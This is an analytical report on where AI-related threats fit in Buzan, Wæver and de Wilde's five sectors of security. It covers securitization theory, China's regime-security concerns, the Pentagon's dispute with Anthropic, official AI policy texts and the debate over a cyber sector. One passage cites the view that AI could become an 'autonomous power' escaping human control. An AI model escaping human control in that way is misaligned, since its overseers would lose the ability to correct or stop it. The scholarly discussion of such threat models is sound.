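# Buzan's five sectors of security and where AI threats fit

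## The five sectors and what counts as a security threat in each

The five sectors of security are a scheme for studying threats and the politics around them. *Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, distinguishes military, political, economic, societal and environmental sectors. Each is a view of security that focuses on one kind of relationship, such as force or trade. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde were members of the Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars named after the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Their book combines two ideas that have separate origins and that scholars can use independently. Buzan, according to the preface, was largely responsible for the sectors, while Wæver supplied securitization, an account of how an issue comes to count as a threat to survival. Politicians and researchers now describe artificial intelligence as a danger to armies,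 elections, livelihoods and even the human species, and it is not obvious where these dangers belong in the scheme.

### From military security to a wider agenda

For most of the Cold War, security studies dealt with nuclear weapons and the Soviet threat to the West. In *The Evolution of International Security Studies* (2009), Buzan and Hansen date the pressure for a broader agenda to the 1970s, when the nuclear relationship between the superpowers was maturing. Economic and environmental security became part of the field in the later Cold War, with some controversy, and societal security followed in the 1990s.

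*European Non-Traditional Security Theory* (Floyd and Croft, 2011) traces the change in Europe to Buzan's *People, States and Fear*, first published in 1983. The book was still about national security, but Buzan argued that nobody could understand a state's security by looking at that state alone. The revised 1991 edition has a section on types of threat by sector, which already uses the familiar five sectors but calls the environmental one "ecological".

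In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver found only a hint in Buzan's book of why all five kinds of problem should be called "security". Military threats had come first because they arrive quickly and because the victor can impose its will on a defeated state. If economic or political means could overturn a country's political order just as thoroughly, they would also raise a security problem.

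By then scholars had split between traditionalists, who wanted to limit security studies to military matters and the politics closest to them, and wideners, who wanted to add economic, societal and environmental issues. Traditionalists mainly objected that widening would make the concept of security incoherent, because if every serious problem is a security problem, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

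Wæver favoured some widening but took this charge seriously. As an example of how it could go wrong, he cited the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, who had tied security to four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Almost anything can damage one of those needs, so almost anything becomes a security problem. Wæver also had a political worry, that speaking of "security" evokes threat and defence and gives the state a large part in the response, which may be a poor way to deal with environmental damage, for example. He therefore proposed to widen the range of threats but keep the distinctive features of security, which were urgency, a claim to extraordinary powers, and the prospect of a loss so complete that no other question would matter afterwards. He was much more cautious about widening what security protects, and added only society to the state.

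The 1998 book turned this proposal into a general test. Buzan and colleagues accepted that many things besides the state could be objects of protection, but they counted an issue as a security issue only if political actors treated it as a matter of survival that justified breaking ordinary rules. They also had to fix an inconsistency in Buzan's earlier work. He had argued for a wide conception of security in *People, States and Fear*, but his theory of regional security, which concerns how neighbouring states' fears interlock, was largely military and political. Floyd and Croft judge that advocates of a wide conception have since won the argument in Europe.

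### How an issue becomes a security issue

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde place public issues on a range from nonpoliticized to politicized to securitized. An issue is nonpoliticized when the state does not deal with it and nobody makes it a matter of public debate. It is politicized when it is part of public policy and requires government decisions and resources. It is securitized when leaders take it out of ordinary debate and handle it quickly, in ways that may violate normal legal and social rules. Hansen and Nissenbaum quote these definitions in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009) but object that almost no issues are nonpoliticized, since states regulate nearly everything in some way. They would reserve that label for issues that attract little political or media attention and that people manage by consensus and technical means.

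Securitization moves an issue to the far end of the range. It begins when a securitizing actor, usually a government or another body with authority, declares that the existence of a referent object is under threat. A referent object is something with a legitimate claim to survive. The declaration is only a securitizing move until an audience accepts it. That audience may be the general public or a much smaller circle of political, military or economic elites. If the audience accepts it, the actor can take exceptional measures that the audience would not otherwise tolerate, such as using emergency powers or force.

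Wæver borrowed the underlying idea from the philosophy of language. Some utterances are speech acts, which perform an action by being said. A person who says "I promise" has made a promise. In the same way, an official who calls something a security matter claims a special right to stop it.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates the process with terrorism. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks do, but governments handle road deaths through ordinary policy. After 11 September 2001, governments presented terrorism as a threat to the survival of whole societies. Large-scale surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and long wars followed because enough of the public and the political class agreed. The process can also be reversed. France and Germany once treated each other as security problems and now conduct normal politics, a change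 that the Copenhagen School calls desecuritization and generally prefers to securitization.

"Survival" has a loose meaning here. Floyd (2019) points out in *Evidence of securitization in the economic sector of security in Europe?* that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde mean threats to the "essential quality of existence" of the referent object. A state can therefore face an existential threat without any risk of ceasing to exist, and a threat to a nation's identity can be existential even if it endangers no one's life.

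The theory also limits what an analyst can conclude. An analyst can establish that a government securitized migration, how it did so and with what effects, but cannot use the theory to judge whether migration really is dangerous or whether the government should have securitized it. Floyd and Croft stress that the analyst has no standing to recommend for or against securitization. They also draw a distinction that matters for the economic sector. On their reading, a securitization exists once the audience accepts it, but it is *successful* only if emergency action also follows and the actor changes its relations with others by breaking rules.

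### What each sector picks out

The 1998 definition describes a sector as a view of the international system through a lens that "highlights one particular aspect" of how its units relate to one another. The units are the same in every sector. Ukraine's crisis of 2013 and 2014, which Floyd discusses at length, began with Russian pressure on Ukrainian trade, an economic matter. The same crisis is military if one looks at Russia's intervention, societal if one looks at the wish of Crimea's Russian majority to join Russia, and political if one looks at President Viktor Yanukovych's struggle to stay in office.

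Each sector has its own grammar, a typical way in which security claims link threats, referent objects and actors, as the table shows. The referent objects in the table largely follow two summaries of the 1998 book, one by Critical Legal Thinking and one in Olteanu's *The Copenhagen School's widening security theory in relation to cybersecurity* (2024). The economic row follows Floyd.

| Sector | Relationship | Usual referent objects | What would threaten their survival | Who usually speaks for them |
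|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Force | The state, its territory and population | Invasion, armed coercion, armed rebellion | Governments and military leaders |
| Political | Authority | Sovereignty, the form of government, the ruling ideology | Loss of legitimacy or recognition, without armed attack | Governments, sometimes international organisations |
| Economic | Trade, production and finance | National economies, key industries, the international economic order | Loss of vital outside supplies, collapse of the financial system | Governments, central banks, bodies such as the International Monetary Fund |
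| Societal | Collective identity | Nations, ethnic groups, religious communities | Changes after which the group could no longer persist as itself | Political, religious and cultural leaders |
| Environmental | Human dependence on the biosphere | The planetary climate, ecosystems, particular species | Irreversible damage or extinction | Scientists, environmental groups, some governments |

The military sector has the most settled account of what counts as a threat, because the idea of security grew out of it. A state faces an armed enemy, and if it loses, the enemy dictates terms on everything else. Buzan found in *The Changing Agenda of Military Security* (2008) that after September 2001, securitization in this sector moved away from states alone towards a much more mixed set of actors and referent objects.

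The political sector differs from the military one mainly in the means of attack. A foreign power can endanger a government's authority without military force by refusing to recognise the government or by encouraging its citizens to regard it as illegitimate.

Societal security is "the ability of a society to persist in its essential character", a definition that Hansen and Nissenbaum trace to a 1993 book by Wæver, Buzan and others. The Copenhagen School distinguishes it from social security because welfare payments concern individuals and are largely an economic matter. The definition allows for a case that older theories of national security handled badly, in which a national, religious or ethnic group feels threatened by its own state and can hardly rely on the government to speak for it.

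Referent objects in the environmental sector range from the planet's climate to a single local species. The sector also fits the emergency model rather poorly. Floyd cites Julia Trombetta, a scholar of environmental security, who found that security practice in this sector often consists of prevention, risk management and resilience, with little use of exceptional powers.

In all five sectors the state has an advantage because it has a historical claim to provide security and the organisation to do it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also observed that medium-sized groups, such as states and nations, had proved the most durable referent objects. Individuals seldom carry enough political weight. Humanity as a whole has rarely commanded the same loyalty, although Buzan and Wæver later coined the term "macrosecuritization" for securitization on that scale.

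### Why the economic sector is awkward

Economists and politicians disagree about what economic security means. The 1998 book sets out three positions. Mercantilists, who think the economy should serve the power of the state, want secure jobs, productivity and independence from foreigners. Liberals want rules that keep markets open and states out of them. Socialists want to protect the poor from the effects of capitalism.

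The liberal position has dominated, and it is the hardest to reconcile with a theory about survival. Competition works only if firms can fail, so, in the book's words, "insecurity is a basic feature of life in a market economy". A company near bankruptcy faces a literal threat to its existence, but under liberal rules it has no right to be saved. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde allow an exception where a collapse would spread, as when the failure of major banks endangers the whole economy. For states, they count an economic problem as a security threat only if it endangers supplies from outside, which excludes trade deficits, foreign competition and most other things politicians call threats to economic security.

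Overlap is a further problem, because many economic dangers threaten survival only through another sector. For example, a government that cannot pay its army has a military problem, and one facing a revolt by hungry citizens has a political problem. Few economic threats to survival remain once such cases are excluded. Buzan and his co-authors never reached a firm answer on whether the economic sector works as a separate category of analysis.

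Floyd thinks that it does, and that the authors made the difficulty worse than necessary. If securitization is whatever an actor and an audience agree to treat as a threat to survival, then an analyst has no grounds for ruling some referent objects illegitimate. Floyd also notes that the chapter on the economic sector contains almost nothing on countermeasures, although the kind of response should help determine which sector a case belongs to.

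Floyd looked for economic securitizations in two episodes from 2013. In the first, Russia tried to stop Ukraine from signing an association agreement with the European Union by tightening customs checks, banning Ukrainian goods and threatening to call in gas debts. Vladimir Putin called the agreement "a major threat" to the Russian economy. In the second, the European Union and the International Monetary Fund bailed out Cyprus on conditions that led the island to impose severe capital controls.

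Whether these cases count as securitization depends on the test. Neither clearly passes if securitization has to give the executive new powers. If the measures need only be new to the issue and setting, Cyprus passes but Ukraine does not, because Russia had already used such measures against its neighbours, as when it banned Georgian and Moldovan wine in 2006. Both pass Floyd's own test, which requires only that the actor, or someone under its instructions, change behaviour and justify the change by citing the earlier warning.

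The economic sector therefore survives without the demand for exceptional measures, but the limit on what counts as security becomes much weaker. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde used that demand to assure traditionalists that a wider agenda need not take in all of politics. Floyd argues that the required link between warning and action still separates security from ordinary policy, but a finance minister who warns of ruin and then raises a tariff could meet that requirement in the course of routine work.

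### How fixed the list is

Nothing in the theory requires exactly five sectors. In *Securitization, sectors and functional differentiation*, Albert and Buzan (2011) asked whether the sectors are only analytical lenses or also match real divisions of modern society, such as the one between politics and the economy, which run by different rules. They concluded that the answer depends heavily on which sociological theory of those divisions one adopts. According to Floyd, they also conceded that the 1998 list followed how people already talked about security. That method doesn't limit the number of sectors, because people talk about security in connection with almost everything. Other scholars have since considered sectors for religion, gender and cyber security.

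Buzan has been relaxed about this, saying in a 2018 interview quoted by Olteanu that there was "absolutely nothing set in stone about sectors". Floyd is stricter and would accept a sector only on evidence of securitizations whose dynamics are sufficiently independent of the other sectors. Countermeasures are among the things to check. If a government sends troops to deal with a water shortage or a wave of migrants, that response moves the problem into the military sector, even if it began in another.

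## The case for sorting AI threats into the five sectors

The phrase "AI threat" identifies a source of danger but not who or what is in danger. An analyst who uses the five sectors has to specify the latter, which is called the referent object. If a chatbot discusses history in a way that a ruling party dislikes, the party's ideology may be at risk while the country's citizens are no worse off. If software replaces half the staff of an insurance company, the staff lose their incomes, but the national economy may grow. A government can describe both as dangers to "the country", and an analyst can check that description by asking what the referent object is.

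Sorting also brings in threats that a military view leaves out. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), American officials and lawmakers fear that China could use powerful AI to improve its surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions. An account limited to these fears would omit that Chinese leaders feared ChatGPT, an American chatbot, partly for its effect on their own authority. A purely military view can also take in too much. AI's civilian and military uses are hard to separate, and *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023) warns of an "in case of doubt, securitize" logic that would draw a wide range of ordinary applications into security policy. Requiring a referent object for each application makes this harder to do.

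### Who has sorted AI this way

Few scholars have tried to sort AI threats into the five sectors. The most direct attempt, *Analysis of the Implications of artificial intelligence on Qatar's foreign policy* (Aksa and Hariri, 2024), examines Qatar's AI plans under headings based on the Copenhagen School's sectors: military, economic, societal, environmental and cyber security. Cyber security replaces the political sector, which the paper includes in its outline of the theory. The paper lists benefits as well as dangers. Autonomous drones and surveillance systems, for example, strengthen Qatar's defences but could lead to escalation with Saudi Arabia or Iran. Hariri, Farrokhi and Mozaffari used a similar list in a Persian article, which considers AI's effects on international security in military, economic, cultural, environmental and media matters.

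A report on AI and Dutch security by Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international affairs, comes close to Buzan's scheme by covering the societal, economic, political and military domains. But it then assesses threats against the six interests in the Netherlands' 2023 security strategy, and this choice of interests determines in advance whose security matters.

Most other work on AI risk uses different categories. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) distinguishes political, cyber and physical domains of impact, and separates misuse from accidents and from slower structural effects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six hazards, including cyber offence, environmental risk and geopolitical risk, and traces the steps from each hazard to the resulting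 harm. These schemes focus on causes, which helps people who want to prevent the harm. They are less useful for identifying who claims to be under threat and who believes the claim.

### Military and political threats

Buzan himself has connected AI with military security, though without using the sectors. In a May 2026 interview with the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, published as *A frenzied transition without hegemony…no one wants to run the world* (Oh and Park, 2026), he said it was fairly clear that AI is part of the arms race. As evidence, he cited the dispute between AI companies and the armed forces in the United States, in which the military argues that AI is central to its power and should therefore be developed as fast as possible.

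Buzan told interviewers he thought it impossible for states to regulate the use of AI in weapons. Many actors are investing heavily and want few constraints, and anyone who proposes limits has to explain what happens if the other side ignores them. He could not imagine states solving this problem while relations were hostile and trust was absent. His argument is therefore mainly about the present state of world politics. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles in the 1970s despite having little trust in each other, but each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Software is much harder to count or confine, which makes Buzan's pessimism more plausible for AI than for missiles.

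In this case the referent object and the speaker are the traditional ones, the state and its armed forces. Determining whether anyone accepts the claim requires separate evidence. Du (2019) looked for such evidence abroad in *Confrontation or Dialogue?*, comparing official American documents on AI with the reactions of friendly states such as Germany, France and Japan.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, belongs in the military sector, but it involves a less familiar threat. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported the government's argument that Anthropic's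 ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The supposed danger was a supplier's control over a tool that the armed forces wanted to use freely, and the argument did not depend on any AI system misbehaving.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument about risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

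These rulings make the case hard to classify. Judges are an unusual audience for a securitizing move because they decide whether a measure is lawful, not whether a danger is grave enough to justify breaking the law. If the California court's reasoning is right, officials exceeded constitutional limits in the name of security, which is close to what the 1998 book describes. If the appeals court is right, the Pentagon used a power it already had, and the case might pass only Floyd's looser test, which doesn't require exceptional measures.

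In China the political sector is at least as important as the military one. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) studied official Chinese statements about AI and argued that the central government was securitizing it to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological backwardness contributed to this, as did concern for regime security, which means keeping the existing political order in power. Zeng uses the concept of securitization and not the five sectors, but the case fits the political sector because part of what the government wants to protect is its own authority.

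ChatGPT became a specific focus of that concern. In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), Zeng describes two Chinese reactions to its success: anxiety about losing ground to the United States and concern about ideological and regime security. The Chinese government responded by regulating generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). It wanted to preserve stability at home while improving China's own technology. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, later caused similar strategic anxiety in the United States.

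Some Chinese scholars describe the political danger in terms that match the 1998 referent objects almost exactly. In an article on AI and political security, Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan list three areas of risk: ideology, political institutions and sovereignty over the country's networks. They expect AI to distance some users from the mainstream ideology and to weaken public identification with the political system. Their framework is the political economy of communication, so they did not arrive at this match by applying Buzan's sectors.

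It is harder to show that China has taken exceptional measures. Where a government already controls public expression closely, new rules for chatbots may simply extend normal policy. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that control and growth have competed in Chinese AI policy since 2017, and that the balance has shifted as leaders reassessed the economy and their technological position. If regime security had taken AI entirely out of ordinary politics, growth would not keep returning as a rival aim. Zeng also argued that an inward-looking, nationalistic security policy could damage the AI industry it was meant to strengthen.

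Democracies have political referent objects too. Boulanin and colleagues describe a fake audio recording that appeared just before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, when parties are supposed to stop campaigning. In it, a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. The candidate denied it was real and later lost to a rival friendlier to Russia. Nobody has firmly established that Russia was directly involved, and observers still dispute whether the recording affected the result. The recording belongs in the political sector because it attacked the legitimacy of an election without force, but this alone does not make it a case of securitization.

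### Jobs, identity and the environment

Job losses fit poorly in the economic sector, though Aksa and Hariri put them there. Unemployment caused by new technology does not normally cut off outside supplies or bring down the whole economy, so Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde would treat it as a serious matter for ordinary politics.

Recent American figures give little reason to overrule them. Unemployment stood at 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or roughly 5,000 a month, and estimated that construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The layoff count relies on employers' stated reasons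 and omits people whom companies never hired. Still, it shows hardship for particular workers rather than a danger to the survival of the American economy. Much faster job losses could change that, though perhaps through the political sector, if a government lost the consent of a large unemployed population.

Dependence on foreign technology comes closer to the 1998 test. A country whose banks, hospitals and power companies relied on AI services from abroad could lose something vital if the supplier cut them off. So could a country that cannot make the chips its own systems run on. Such claims fit the economic sector as it stands, because the danger comes through trade and the object under threat is the functioning of the economy.

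The societal sector covers threats to a group's ability to persist as itself, so it is narrower than its name suggests. An unfair hiring algorithm can harm thousands of people without posing such a threat. *Imagining the Impossible* (Malmio, 2025) describes an indirect effect, in which bias in AI systems increases polarization and intolerance, which eventually worsens security. Such bias could become a societal threat if a religious or ethnic minority came to believe that AI systems were helping to erase it. Otherwise it is a social harm that may affect security.

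Language and culture provide the clearer case. Aksa and Hariri mention that AI systems insensitive to local conditions could erode Qatar's culture, and Qatar uses AI to digitise Arabic material. The referent object here is an identity that a community might lose. But digitising texts is ordinary cultural policy, and no leader in the example tells Qataris that their survival as a people is at stake.

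The environmental case has a similar gap. Aksa and Hariri warn that the computing needed for data centres and AI models may strain Qatar's energy and water supplies. AI also helps the country monitor its environment and manage resources. They propose including sustainability in planning for AI infrastructure, which is not an emergency measure. Whether a threat is environmental also depends on the referent object. If residents object that a data centre has raised their electricity bills, their complaint is economic. If engineers fear that it will overload the grid, the danger is to infrastructure. The complaint becomes environmental when someone argues that the emissions or water use threaten a climate, river or aquifer on which people depend. Even then, AI is one of many users of energy and water, so an environmental group may have more reason to securitize the damage than AI itself.

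### What three governments mean by AI safety

Official texts are another way to find out what governments think AI endangers. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, the American Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. It uses securitization theory rather than the five sectors.

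Guo and Zhang turned each set of texts into a network in which terms are points and a line joins two terms that tend to occur within 15 words of each other. They measured this tendency with normalised pointwise mutual information. If p(a) and p(b) are the shares of 15-word windows that contain each term, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both, the measure is log[p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))] divided by −log p(a,b). It is zero if the terms appear together only as often as chance would predict, and one if neither ever appears without the other. They also ranked terms by how many others they connect to and, separately, by how well connected those others are. They took the second ranking as a sign of how a government puts its policy into practice.

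| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | High risk | Risk | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Leading terms in the second ranking | Conformity assessment, notified bodies | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Term most closely tied to "safety" | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |

On this evidence, Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments use the same words for different things. The EU treats AI as a product that must pass inspection before sale. The United States treats it as a system that engineers and regulators can make more reliable, industry by industry. China treats it as part of the infrastructure of social order. Guo and Zhang doubt that agreement on the word "safety" can produce common rules, since each government would mean something different by it.

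The European and Chinese results have more support than the American one. In the EU texts, "health" appears in 975 windows, 715 of which also contain "safety". In the American texts, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". If the windows advance one word at a time, as the many counts in multiples of 15 suggest, a word used once will appear in exactly 15 windows. The closest American association may therefore rest on a single use of "robustness", and the second closest on a single use of "reliability". The prominence of education, employment and finance is better evidence for the American pattern. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

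Guo and Zhang do not apply Buzan's scheme, but in it China's concern with stability belongs in the political sector. The European concern with health and fundamental rights has no obvious place, because it is about protecting individuals, whom the Copenhagen School considered weak referent objects. The American concern with reliable systems in schools, workplaces and banks hardly involves survival.

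This raises a doubt about the study's starting point, that all three governments have securitized AI. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 American statements and documents, including the same Executive Order 14110. It distinguishes a language of threat, with an adversary, urgency and exceptional measures, from a language of risk, which supports precaution and regulation. It places the order mainly in the risk group, since its most common codes were risk, at about 42%, and regulation, at about 20%. *Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius, 2025) reaches a comparable view of the EU. It describes the EU's approach as "riskification" and identifies the referent objects as fundamental rights, the democratic political system and safety. If these readings are right, much official AI policy concerns dangers that governments expect to manage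 by ordinary means, and sorting it into the sectors could make it look more like security policy than it is.

### Whether sorting makes the analyst an advocate

The political scientist Johan Eriksson raised this problem for the Copenhagen School in *Observers or Advocates?* (1999), where he questioned whether scholars can divide security into sectors and still claim only to observe how others securitize. A list of environmental or societal threats looks like a claim that they are threats. The analyst who draws it up may be helping to widen the security agenda, and has not yet shown that anyone has securitized these issues.

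The objection applies to some of the work on AI. Aksa and Hariri describe AI as a securitized technology, but their summary mostly lists opportunities and dangers under each heading, without identifying a securitizing actor, an audience or an exceptional measure. They then recommend policies for Qatar. Zhang and Xu likewise describe political risks and then advise the Chinese state on how to reduce them, including through stronger human control over what algorithms recommend. Readers will need other sources to judge whether AI endangers Chinese political institutions, or whether those institutions deserve protection.

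The Copenhagen School replies that analysts use a sector only to decide where to look for security claims that others make. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply this principle to AI, pointing out that securitization shows that a portrayal of danger has persuaded people, not that the danger is real. The school also prefers to keep issues in normal politics. According to Hisarlıoglu's *Guvenliklestirme* (2019), a Turkish introduction to securitization, the school warns that an inflated security agenda could disrupt democratic and political processes.

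This answers the objection that anyone who sorts threats must endorse them all. A reader can accept Zeng's account of China, for instance, without agreeing that the Communist Party's authority should be protected from chatbots. The argument is less convincing as a claim to neutrality, because a preference for normal politics is itself a political position. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells end by recommending that governments manage AI through conventional policy and risk management. Buzan also went beyond observation in his 2026 interview, where he judged regulation of military AI impossible and called the weakness of global institutions during the climate crisis a misfortune for humanity. Scholars can hold such views and still report accurately who has securitized what, as long as readers can tell the views from the reporting. This takes particular care with AI, because the same experts often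 study the danger, warn the public about it and advise the governments that respond.

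## Whether AI cuts across the sectors or needs one of its own

Computer security raised this question before AI did. In 1998 Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde treated the Pentagon's warnings that hackers could wreck vital infrastructure as an attempt at securitization with "no cascading effects on other security issues", and did not give computer security its own sector. Hansen and Nissenbaum argued eleven years later that events had made this judgement out of date. They cited the prominent place of cyber security in the US Department of Homeland Security, the national strategy the United States published for it in 2003, and the NATO-backed cyber defence centre that Estonia had by 2008. They also cited a presidential commission from 1996, but it predates the 1998 book and so cannot show what changed afterwards.

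Cascading effects are an awkward test for a sector because a threat that spreads to armies, banks and elections looks important but becomes harder to separate from the sectors it reaches. Cyber security could fail the 1998 test if its threats spread too little, but threats that spread widely enough to pass it may lack the independent dynamics that Floyd demands.

### The dispute over a cyber sector

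Hansen and Nissenbaum had to show what a cyber sector would protect. A computer network is a poor referent object by itself, since few people would accept emergency measures to protect servers. But securitizing actors link the network to something with a stronger claim to protection, such as the state, the nation or the economy, and they link individuals to these larger objects in the same way. When the American government defended digital surveillance after September 2001 and civil liberties groups opposed it, both sides were arguing about what the state and the individual owe each other. Ronald Deibert, another scholar of internet security, had divided the field into four discourses with separate referent objects. Hansen and Nissenbaum thought this division missed the links between those objects.

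They also described three grammars of cyber security. One of these, *hypersecuritization*, relies on scenarios in which one failure sets off others almost at once, until finance, society and defence break down together. Buzan had used the word for exaggerated threats and excessive countermeasures. Hansen and Nissenbaum dropped exaggeration from the definition, because an analyst who calls a threat exaggerated claims to know its real size. No such disaster had happened, which made the warnings easy to dismiss but also hard to refute. People who warned of nuclear war could point to Hiroshima, but those who warned of cyber disaster had only analogies such as an "electronic Pearl Harbor".

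*Everyday security practices* connect these scenarios with ordinary experience. Someone who has lost money to credit card fraud may find it easier to believe that foreign hackers could loot a bank. Governments and companies also tell users that one careless download can endanger everyone else, treating each user as both a partner in security and a possible threat.

*Technification* means presenting an issue as one that only experts can handle, in the service of a goal that nobody needs to debate. This keeps the issue out of public argument, whereas desecuritization would return it there. The two can look alike because technification makes the language calm and technical.

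Hansen and Nissenbaum applied all this to Estonia. In 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of a park in central Tallinn, and many ethnic Russians saw this as a threat to their standing in the country. The protests led to 1,300 arrests and one death. Attackers then flooded Estonian websites with traffic and brought down those of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks. Officials called this an attack on national independence, and the claim was more persuasive because Estonia saw itself as a digital pioneer that had escaped its Soviet past. NATO sent experts and later adopted a cyber defence policy, but it did not invoke its commitment to collective defence. Estonia could not prove that the Russian state was responsible, and the attackers did not penetrate electricity or transport systems. Hansen and Nissenbaum therefore count the securitization as at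 least partly successful.

Olteanu reads the same case differently, arguing that Estonian leaders presented the attacks as the latest method of Russia, a threat they already recognised. In this reading, the same people argued for both cyber and military defence, and they were protecting the same territory. Olteanu accepts that governments have securitized cyber threats, but they have also securitized terrorism, which has no sector of its own. A cyber sector would need its own referent objects and actors, and Olteanu finds none. Internet banking, for example, belongs to the economic sector, and classified networks belong to the military and political ones.

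The original five sectors would have trouble meeting that standard. Governments speak for the state in the military, political and economic sectors, which differ in the relationship each one picks out. Olteanu's evidence that cyber threats already belong to all five sectors is also uneven. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme plainly has a military side, and the WannaCry extortion campaign of 2017 reached networks in over 150 countries. The environmental examples, however, are activists who broke into computers to protest against carbon trading and the destruction of nature, and their hacking did not threaten the environment.

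Hansen and Nissenbaum concede that all three grammars occur in other sectors. They claim only that the grammars are especially strong in cyber security and reinforce one another there.

Buzan left the question open. In a 2018 interview, he told Leonie Tanczer of University College London that there was quite a debate about whether cyberspace was part of other sectors or a separate one. The interview goes further on technology in general, where Tanczer and Buzan (2019), in *Technology*, propose to stop seeing technology as a "sector" and to treat it as a variable that affects every domain of the international system. If that is right, AI changes how all five sectors work, and it is a mistake to ask which one it belongs to.

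### The same tests applied to AI

Neither Hansen and Nissenbaum nor Olteanu applied these tests to AI. Applied to it, they give mixed results.

The referent object is the weakest part of the case for a separate AI sector. People want to keep computer networks running, but in most warnings about AI the technology is the danger and something else, such as an army or an election, needs protection. A government may want to protect a valuable AI model from theft, but what it fears is losing a military or commercial advantage, which the military and economic sectors already cover. A better candidate would be people's ability to control the machines they rely on, but those who fear losing that control usually speak for humanity as a whole.

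The case for a separate AI sector is stronger when it comes to actors. AI companies build the systems, test them for dangerous abilities and warn governments about the results. Private firms were important in Hansen and Nissenbaum's account too, because they owned much of the network and had much of the expertise. But those firms were mostly defending their systems against outsiders, while an AI company may be warning about its own product.

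An AI system might also become an actor itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) distinguishes people who see AI as a powerful but manageable "normal technology" from those who expect it to become an "autonomous power" that could escape human control. The "normal technology" view fits Tanczer and Buzan's idea of a variable. The "autonomous power" view adds a new kind of attacker, though the five-sector scheme has never defined a sector by who the attacker is.

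All three grammars fit AI. Warnings of AI disaster often involve an unprecedented failure of several systems at once. Many people have used a chatbot that invented facts, and governments depend on a small number of specialists to tell them what the newest models can do. But because the same grammars fit both AI and cyber security, they can hardly justify a separate sector for each. Anyone persuaded by Hansen and Nissenbaum has more reason to widen a cyber sector to include AI than to add another.

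An AI sector would also need to be defined by its own type of relationship, as the military sector is defined by force. That relationship might be human reliance on decisions that nobody can check. The sector would then resemble the environmental sector, which rests on a different kind of dependence. But it would become a security sector only if leaders managed to securitize that reliance.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

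On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. According to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not affect the newer standards from NIST, the American standards agency, which use different mathematics to resist attack by quantum computers. The companies did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods.

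American officials had already issued a warning on 2 December. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to new encryption faster. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, described this as a disagreement between the government and its own agency.

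None of these bodies used the five sectors, so the placements here are this report's own. The military placement is the easiest, because the NSA was addressing people who run classified and military networks, and an enemy who could read their traffic would have an advantage in war.

In the political sector, the danger would be to the state's authority. Cryptographic signatures help citizens check that an online tax demand or court order comes from the government. If forgers could imitate these signatures, officials would struggle to prove that their orders were genuine. Estonia faced a milder form of this problem in 2007, when attackers posted a fake letter of apology from the prime minister.

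Payments also rely on cryptography. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) makes an exception for failures that endanger a whole economy. A loss of trust that spread from bank to bank would meet that exception, but one company's loss of customer data would not.

The weaknesses are harder to place in the societal and environmental sectors. A persecuted minority could lose the private channels it uses to preserve its religion, and attackers who forged commands to a chemical plant could poison a river. Both are possible, but each requires several further steps after the encryption fails, and the companies' statement mentions neither. With effort, an analyst can place the weaknesses in all five sectors, but the most urgent official warning concerned only military and classified networks.

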